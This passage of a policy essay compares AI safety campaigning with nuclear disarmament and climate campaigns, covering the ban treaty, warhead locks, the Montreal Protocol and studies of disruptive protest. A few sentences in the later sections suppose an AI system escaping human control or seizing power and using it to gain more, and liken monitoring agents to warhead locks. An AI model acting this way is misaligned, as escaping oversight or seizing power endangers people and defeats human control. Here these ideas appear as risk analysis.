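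Reagan saw the film before the broadcast. In his diary, quoted by Mental Floss, he called it "very effective" and said it left him "greatly depressed". David Craig, a former television producer, has written a book arguing that the film helped to end the Cold War, according to GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023). But Reagan concluded in his diary that the United States needed a deterrent. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy, and Reagan continued to insist on the missiles in Europe. In January 1984 he did call for a world without nuclear weapons, although by then he had also faced months of protest and was about to run for re-election.

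### A ban without the nuclear powers

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in 2007, demanded a treaty that would make the weapons illegal for everyone. It worked with the Red Cross and sympathetic governments and emphasised what the weapons do to people. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

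No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. Its text, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), would require such a country to submit a plan for irreversibly eliminating its nuclear programme, and to do so within 60 days of the treaty taking effect for it. Most of the countries that joined had no nuclear weapons and did not depend on an ally's. ICAN's success could therefore be explained less by the strength of its campaign than by how little the treaty required of the governments that voted for it.

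Members of the nuclear weapons ban treaty held their first review conference in New York this week. They adopted a declaration condemning the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

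Supporters hope that the ban will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful to own. So far, the nuclear powers have moved away from disarmament. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 (Dawn, *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail*). In May, a conference on the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which, unlike the ban, includes nuclear powers, ended without agreement (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

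ICAN failed even though much of the public agreed with its goal. Wittner cites a 2008 poll of 21 countries in which 77 percent of Americans favoured an international agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence could likewise win large majorities in polls and more than 100 member countries, but not the two countries that have most of the frontier developers.

### The locks on the warheads

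In the late 1950s, the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft. A pilot who lost his mind or an officer whose position was about to fall might have been able to use one. The remedy was the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a warhead from working until someone enters the right code.

The idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons came from people with security clearances. Iklé proposed it in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), a memorandum for RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military. In 1961, Marvin Stern of the Pentagon proposed electronic and mechanical interlocks, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, OpEdNews' reprint of National Security Archive research. The reprint also describes pressure from Congress's atomic energy committee, which asked whether the United States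 had legally "lost possession" of weapons on allied aircraft. That pressure was political, but it came from a few members of Congress rather than from marchers.

On 6 June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by US forces. In a secret memo attached to the order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Wiesner listed what the locks might do, from stopping a single disturbed person to making a stolen weapon useless. The existing equipment could not do everything on the list, but he thought it good enough to install while engineers developed something better. Kennedy chose the most extensive of five options. Wiesner expected it to cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

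Wiesner, who had direct experience of both kinds of safety measure, was also the adviser who credited protesters with the test ban. Public pressure was far more useful for the test ban than for the locks. The locks were cheap, no foreign rival had to agree to them, and they gave the president more control over his own weapons without reducing their number. The test ban restricted what weapons scientists could do and needed the consent of the Soviet Union and two thirds of the Senate.

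Some AI safety measures resemble the locks. A developer that builds more secure test environments or monitors its own agents gains more control over systems it already wants to control. Better alignment methods may spread for the same reason, as Green-Lowe expects. Compulsory outside audits, public incident reports and a coordinated slowdown take something away from the developer, so they are more like the test ban.

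But the locks also show the limits of relying on insiders. Even this inexpensive measure took almost four years to go from Iklé's memorandum to Kennedy's order. It made unauthorized use of a weapon less likely, but did not reduce the danger that a president would authorize its use. The Pentagon also had no competitor that could win customers by leaving out the locks. An AI company might skip an equally sensible measure if it delayed a new model by three weeks, and governments might then have to require such measures by law.

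### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who warn about AI have often invited the comparison, as the Center for AI Safety did in its 2023 statement.

The two races also began in a similar way, with help from some of the people most worried about the technology. The Franck group said that American scientists had urged their government to build the bomb mainly because they feared that Germany would do so first. Sam Altman reasoned similarly about Google before he helped to found OpenAI.

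Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the comparison with AI fails on a point that matters to campaigners, because nobody remembers an AI takeover. In their view, *The Day After* could move people in 1983 because nuclear war was not remote from their experience. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of adults remembered the bombing of cities in Europe and Asia.

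This probably helps explain the strength of the movements in Japan and Western Europe. It explains less about the United States, where no city had been bombed and most of the younger marchers in New York had been born after the war. They had learned, partly from films and scientists, to fear something they had never experienced. But they knew that the weapons existed and worked, whereas many people still doubt that an AI system could escape human control.

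Some people therefore expect AI safety to be taken seriously only after an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Such a disaster would kill people, and it might also leave nobody able to negotiate a treaty afterwards. An atomic bomb can't act after it explodes, but an AI system that had seized enough power to shock the world might use that power to gain more.

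## What the climate campaigns achieved

No single event has shown the public the danger of climate change as Hiroshima showed the danger of nuclear weapons. Climate change does its harm gradually, mostly by worsening familiar disasters such as floods and droughts, so the public has had to learn about the danger largely from scientists. This makes climate policy a good test of whether expert warnings lead to laws. In the United States, the warnings soon led to agreements that cost little, but most measures that would have cost somebody a great deal failed.

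| Year | Measure | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Senate approved it unanimously in 1988 |
| 1992 | UN climate convention, without binding limits | Senate approved it without a roll-call vote |
| 1993 | Tax on energy | Clinton administration abandoned it |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol, with binding limits for rich countries | Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate |
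| 2009–10 | Cap on carbon emissions | Passed the House and died in the Senate |
| 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act, with subsidies for clean energy | Passed on Democratic votes; Republicans repealed part of it in 2025 |

### Hansen's warning and what followed

In the summer of 1988, James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told Congress that he was "99 percent certain" that the greenhouse effect had arrived. The weather helped his case. Drought had lowered the Mississippi so far that barges had trouble getting through, and Yellowstone National Park was on fire. But according to Jeffrey Heninger's *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, published by AI Impacts, many of Hansen's colleagues thought the evidence was not yet that strong, and a few rebuked him in public. Kotcher's later experiment on scientists' credibility did not measure this kind of criticism from colleagues.

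Officials responded quickly. In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to summarise the science for them, and Ronald Reagan's administration did much to design it. In 1989 Margaret Thatcher became the first head of government to raise climate change at the UN. President George H. W. Bush supported the climate convention of 1992, which did not commit any country to a specific cut in emissions.

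Climate policies met opposition when somebody had to pay for them. Bill Clinton's 1993 energy tax was a poor climate policy because it covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit hardly any carbon dioxide. Each exemption for one industry encouraged others to ask for their own. Four years later, the Senate voted unanimously against any treaty that limited emissions in rich countries but not in developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol then set limits only for rich countries.

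The Clinton administration campaigned hard for the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. Surveys before and after the debate found that more people had become aware of climate change, but overall support for action stayed the same because strong Democrats moved toward the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it. Heninger says that the 2006 documentary by Clinton's former vice president Al Gore, *An Inconvenient Truth*, also left overall opinion unchanged while the parties moved further apart.

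The film did prompt some people to act. The economist Grant Jacobsen found that purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, rose by about 50 percent near cinemas that showed it. He also found signs that many of the new buyers did not renew a year later.

### Organised doubt and the party split

In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements and political donations before it disbanded in 2001. Conservative think tanks used industry money to hire sceptics, who argued that the science was highly uncertain and that action would damage the economy. They only needed to make the argument look unresolved. After Republicans took control of Congress in 1994, committees invited about as many sceptics as mainstream climate scientists, and the press presented two sides until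 2003 or 2004. Some of the doubt was insincere. In 1995 the coalition's technical advisers told it that nobody could deny the basic science of the greenhouse effect.

Heninger thinks environmentalists could have prevented the party split. Republican and Democratic voters were moving closer together on the environment in the 1980s. Climate scientists and environmental groups then allied themselves with Democrats, above all Gore, and did not seriously look for a Republican of similar standing. Most conservative think tanks had no public position on climate change until about 1996, so there was apparently time to win some over. Heninger also points out that the environment is not a partisan issue in France or South Korea, where politics is otherwise highly partisan.

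A reader on LessWrong objects in *A review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* that Heninger offers little evidence about what environmental groups chose to do, and writes as if they could have "magicked up a Republican Al Gore". The reader suggests that a split was inevitable once climate policy threatened the profits of a powerful industry. The timing fits both explanations, since the proposals Heninger considers badly designed were also the first expensive ones. The split may also have older roots, as *The Creation of Enemies* (Orford, 2021) studies conservative polarisation over the environment between 1945 and 1981, before the alliances Heninger blames.

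The allies had mixed motives. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator, said openly that supporters of energy conservation should "try to ride the global warming issue", because conservation would be right even if the theory was wrong. Anyone who suspected that climate change was a pretext for policies Democrats already wanted could quote him. AI campaigners who fear human extinction but talk about jobs or children risk similar suspicion.

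Becoming one party's cause did not help environmentalists. AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?* finds that public support stayed flat or fell, Congress passed fewer major laws, and presidents' actions fluctuated.

### Britain's long consensus

Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008 with the support of every major party, and only a few MPs voted against it. Friends of the Earth had spent three years campaigning for such a law. David Cameron, then leader of the Conservative opposition, wanted to show that his party had changed, so the two main parties competed to look greener.

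The act made a long-term target legally binding, required governments to set five-year limits on emissions, and created an independent committee to report on progress. It left the methods for cutting emissions largely open, so later governments could change them without reopening the argument about the goal. This may be a useful model for anyone worried that early AI laws will lock in bad rules. In 2019 a Conservative government strengthened the target to net zero emissions by 2050.

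Heninger cites Britain's Conservatives as proof that the right can support climate policy. They long did, but in October 2025 their leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act of 2008. The parties had already split in 2023 over new North Sea oil and gas licences. British coal mining had mostly disappeared before 2008, so the act initially threatened no powerful domestic industry, whereas a ban on new licences threatened one that was still operating. This supports the reader who blamed a clash of interests. If that reader is right, Republicans and Democrats may cooperate on AI only until a law seriously threatens the companies' profits.

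### Cap and trade, then subsidies

In 2007, company executives and the leaders of large environmental organisations formed a partnership to get "cap and trade" through the US Congress. Under this system, the government would set a limit on total carbon emissions and lower it over the following decades, and companies would buy and sell permits to emit. The idea came from economists who liked markets, and John McCain, the 2008 Republican presidential candidate, had repeatedly sponsored similar bills. The partnership therefore expected votes from both parties.

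After months of bargaining, the House passed a bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. That summer, activists from the conservative Tea Party movement harangued the bill's supporters at town hall meetings, while well-funded advertisements targeted senators. Supporters hurriedly organized a national publicity campaign. McCain and the other Republican senators backed away, and in July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader gave up on the legislation.

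In *Naming the Problem*, Skocpol (2013), a political scientist at Harvard, argues that the partnership spent years on an agreement among insiders and had too few organised supporters around the country when it needed them. She also argues that the attempt left its opponents stronger. She contrasts the partnership with the campaign for health reform, which invested more in building a coalition and succeeded in the same Congress. The comparison is a little unfair, because Democrats could pass health reform without any Republicans, while Democrats from coal and oil states were reluctant to vote for a carbon cap. Skocpol acknowledges that these regional divisions and the 60 votes needed in the Senate made the failure unsurprising.

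Some environmentalists in Washington instead said the recession had made the bill impossible, and others said President Obama could have passed it if he had tried. Skocpol points out that these explanations contradict each other.

Consultants advised environmentalists to talk about green jobs, public health and foreign oil instead of global warming. One leader complained, "I can't work on a problem if I cannot name it." Segerie saw a similar omission in the joint submission on AI, which named no risks.

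Congress finally passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. It provided about $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly through tax credits for clean power, electric cars and factories. By then climate policy had a popular movement behind it. In 2018 young activists had occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was soon to be speaker of the House, and in 2019 Democratic presidential candidates had competed over their climate plans.

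But the movement was only part of the reason the law passed the Senate. The final text came from private talks between the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia. The law also paid people to use clean energy instead of charging them for carbon, and it needed only a simple majority under a special procedure for budget bills. Popular pressure probably made climate one of the Democrats' top priorities, but the deal between Schumer and Manchin determined what they could pass.

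Many of the new factories were in Republican districts, which supporters hoped would protect the law. In 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders to keep some of the credits. But in July 2025, all but two House Republicans voted for a budget law that ended the credit for new electric cars within three months and cut short those for wind and solar power. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal power and batteries largely survived. Subsidies had made climate policy easier to pass, but local jobs did not lead most Republicans to defend it against their own party.

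### Ozone and the substitutes

The Montreal Protocol is the great success of environmental diplomacy. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned most of them. This caused consumers little hardship because manufacturers could use other gases or a simple pump.

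Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder, and CFC manufacturers resisted further rules. DuPont, the largest, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation began to look less likely. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont said it could produce substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Governments agreed on the protocol in September 1987, and Reagan called it "a monumental achievement".

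The protocol succeeded partly because substitutes were available, but companies worked on those substitutes when they expected regulation and slowed down when they did not. Political pressure and research each made the other more useful. There were also few producers, and they could sell the substitutes themselves, which gave DuPont a commercial reason to accept a ban. Oil companies had much less to gain from phasing out oil.

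An alignment method that made models safer without making them slower or more expensive would be equivalent to a CFC substitute. The ozone case suggests that the threat of a law could speed up the invention of such methods. But one group of CFC substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments had time to correct the mistake, and in 2016 they agreed to limit those gases too.

### What disruptive protest did to opinion

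In 2019 young people began to protest on a scale that AI campaigners have not approached. More than 1.4 million pupils in 128 countries walked out of school, according to the organisers. That April, Extinction Rebellion blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days, and police made more than 1,000 arrests.

Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, surveyed the same Britons before, during and after these blockades, with 832 participants in the first survey, 540 in the second and 442 in the third. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9 to 50 percent. Concern about the environment rose by 0.16 of a standard deviation, about twice what Broockman and Kalla achieved with doorstep conversations. People became more divided about disruptive protest, but not about the environment. On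 average, they did not become more willing to be activists.

Kenward and Brick think the blockades probably caused some of the rise in concern, but their evidence is fairly weak. Concern rose about as much among people who had still not heard of Extinction Rebellion as among those who had just learned of it. In a separate experiment, 1,441 people saw a BBC report on the protest, a Daily Mail article, a video by Extinction Rebellion or an unrelated item about Shakespeare's house, and none of the coverage changed their concern. The BBC also showed a David Attenborough documentary about climate change during the blockades. Extinction Rebellion collected the data and Kenward took part in the protest, though he and Brick published their data and methods.

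The policy results are just as hard to attribute. Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019 and in June adopted the 2050 net zero target. But the government had asked its advisers about that target the previous October, before Extinction Rebellion's first large protests. The group also wanted net zero by 2025.

Experiments show more clearly how disruption affects people who read about it. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports six experiments on various movements. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six and support for its cause in five. Climate protest seems to do less damage to its cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, on 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint.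 They thought less of the activists who blockaded, but in the British experiment, reading about the blockade made them more concerned about climate change and more willing to act. Similarly, *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) found that people disliked obstruction but did not significantly change their support for climate goals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reaches the opposite conclusion about support for climate policies, so the question is not settled.

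Disruptive protest may make an issue seem more important while reducing support for what the protesters demand. In an experiment by Clara Vandeweerdt, people in Denmark and Britain who read a news article about a disruptive protest were 10 to 19 percent more likely than a control group to name climate change as a major issue. But *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) reports that Danes who read about activists blocking a road to stop new motorways became more supportive of the motorways. Protesters who want people to think about AI could accept this trade-off more easily than those who want a pause in its development.

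The British group Just Stop Oil became widely known, but few people could say what it wanted. It threw soup at a Van Gogh painting and interrupted Wimbledon to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, found that its small actions got more press coverage in April 2023 than a peaceful march at least a hundred times larger. When they surveyed 250 people that July, 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 17 of the 250 could state its demand fairly accurately. The group was very unpopular (16 percent of the public viewed it favourably), though concern about climate change stayed high.

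The number of press articles about oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. The Conservative government used Just Stop Oil to attack Labour, which opposed new licences, and public opinion briefly moved in favour of drilling. Berglund and colleagues attribute this shift to the government's arguments, which is reasonable because most people did not know what Just Stop Oil wanted. Ministers also cited the group to justify harsher protest laws, and judges sent five of its activists to prison for four to five years.

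Radical groups sometimes help moderate groups by making them look reasonable, which researchers call the radical flank effect. In an experiment on 1,407 Austrian adults, the effect appeared only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals. That is encouraging for a group like PauseAI, unless Leicht is right that the public cannot tell AI safety groups apart. Berglund and colleagues note that surveys around real protests have found only a very small effect.

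### Comparing the size of the two fields

Segerie argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that AI safety is tiny compared with the climate movement. He says that the UN climate convention had admitted 3,907 nongovernmental organisations as observers by its 2025 conference, while about 45 organisations with some 500 staff work on the non-technical side of AI safety.

He rightly calls the comparison loose. UNFCCC's *Statistics* lists business groups, trade unions, farmers and local authorities among the convention's observers, and some of them lobby against climate policy. Many are also inactive. Only 3,201 states and organisations of every kind took part in the 2025 conference, according to UNFCCC (2025). The AI figure leaves out some 600 people who do technical safety research, but it includes policy staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and dozens of officials at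 the EU's AI Office, whom few people would call campaigners. It might be fairer to compare only groups that deal with the UN. Segerie knows of fewer than five AI safety organisations that regularly do, so the gap would still be very large even if a large share of the climate observers were excluded.

Climate campaigners do not control the negotiations, despite their numbers. InfoAmazonia's *One in every 25 COP30 attendees works for the oil industry* (2025) reports that a coalition of campaign groups counted 1,602 fossil fuel representatives at the 2025 conference, about one in every 25 participants and more than any national delegation except Brazil's. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record that year. They would probably have been higher without the campaigns, but they were still rising after nearly four decades of warnings and campaigning by thousands of organisations.

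### Where AI differs

AI should be easier to regulate than fossil fuels in one respect. Almost everyone burns fossil fuels, while only a few companies build frontier models, and those companies depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips. The market for frontier AI is therefore closer to the market for CFCs than to the market for oil.

AI companies also can't easily deny the danger as the Global Climate Coalition did, because several of their leaders have signed warnings about it. Their opponents question the motives behind the warnings instead. A sceptic could check Hansen's claim against thermometers, but there is no comparable measurement of how close an AI system is to escaping control. The nearest equivalent to the IPCC's reports is the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio. After an update to it came out in October 2025, Connor Leahy, another prominent voice on AI risk,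 complained that the update did not discuss superintelligence or existential risk.

Climate campaigners can show people pictures of floods. *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) describes Extinction Rebellion's Facebook trial, in which the most effective advertisement combined a picture of flooding with an instruction not to stand idly by, although the trial measured clicks rather than attendance. AI campaigners can cite the Hugging Face break-in, but it is harder to illustrate with a photograph.

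The biggest differences between climate change and AI alignment are the time available and the value of partial success. Britain passed its act 20 years after Hansen's testimony, and the United States passed its first large climate law 34 years after it. People who expect superintelligence within a few years think there is much less time. Every tonne of carbon left in the ground reduces warming a little, so a climate campaign that gets half of what it wants still does some good. If a single misaligned AI system could cause a catastrophe, persuading half of the developers to be careful might achieve much less than half of what persuading all of them would.
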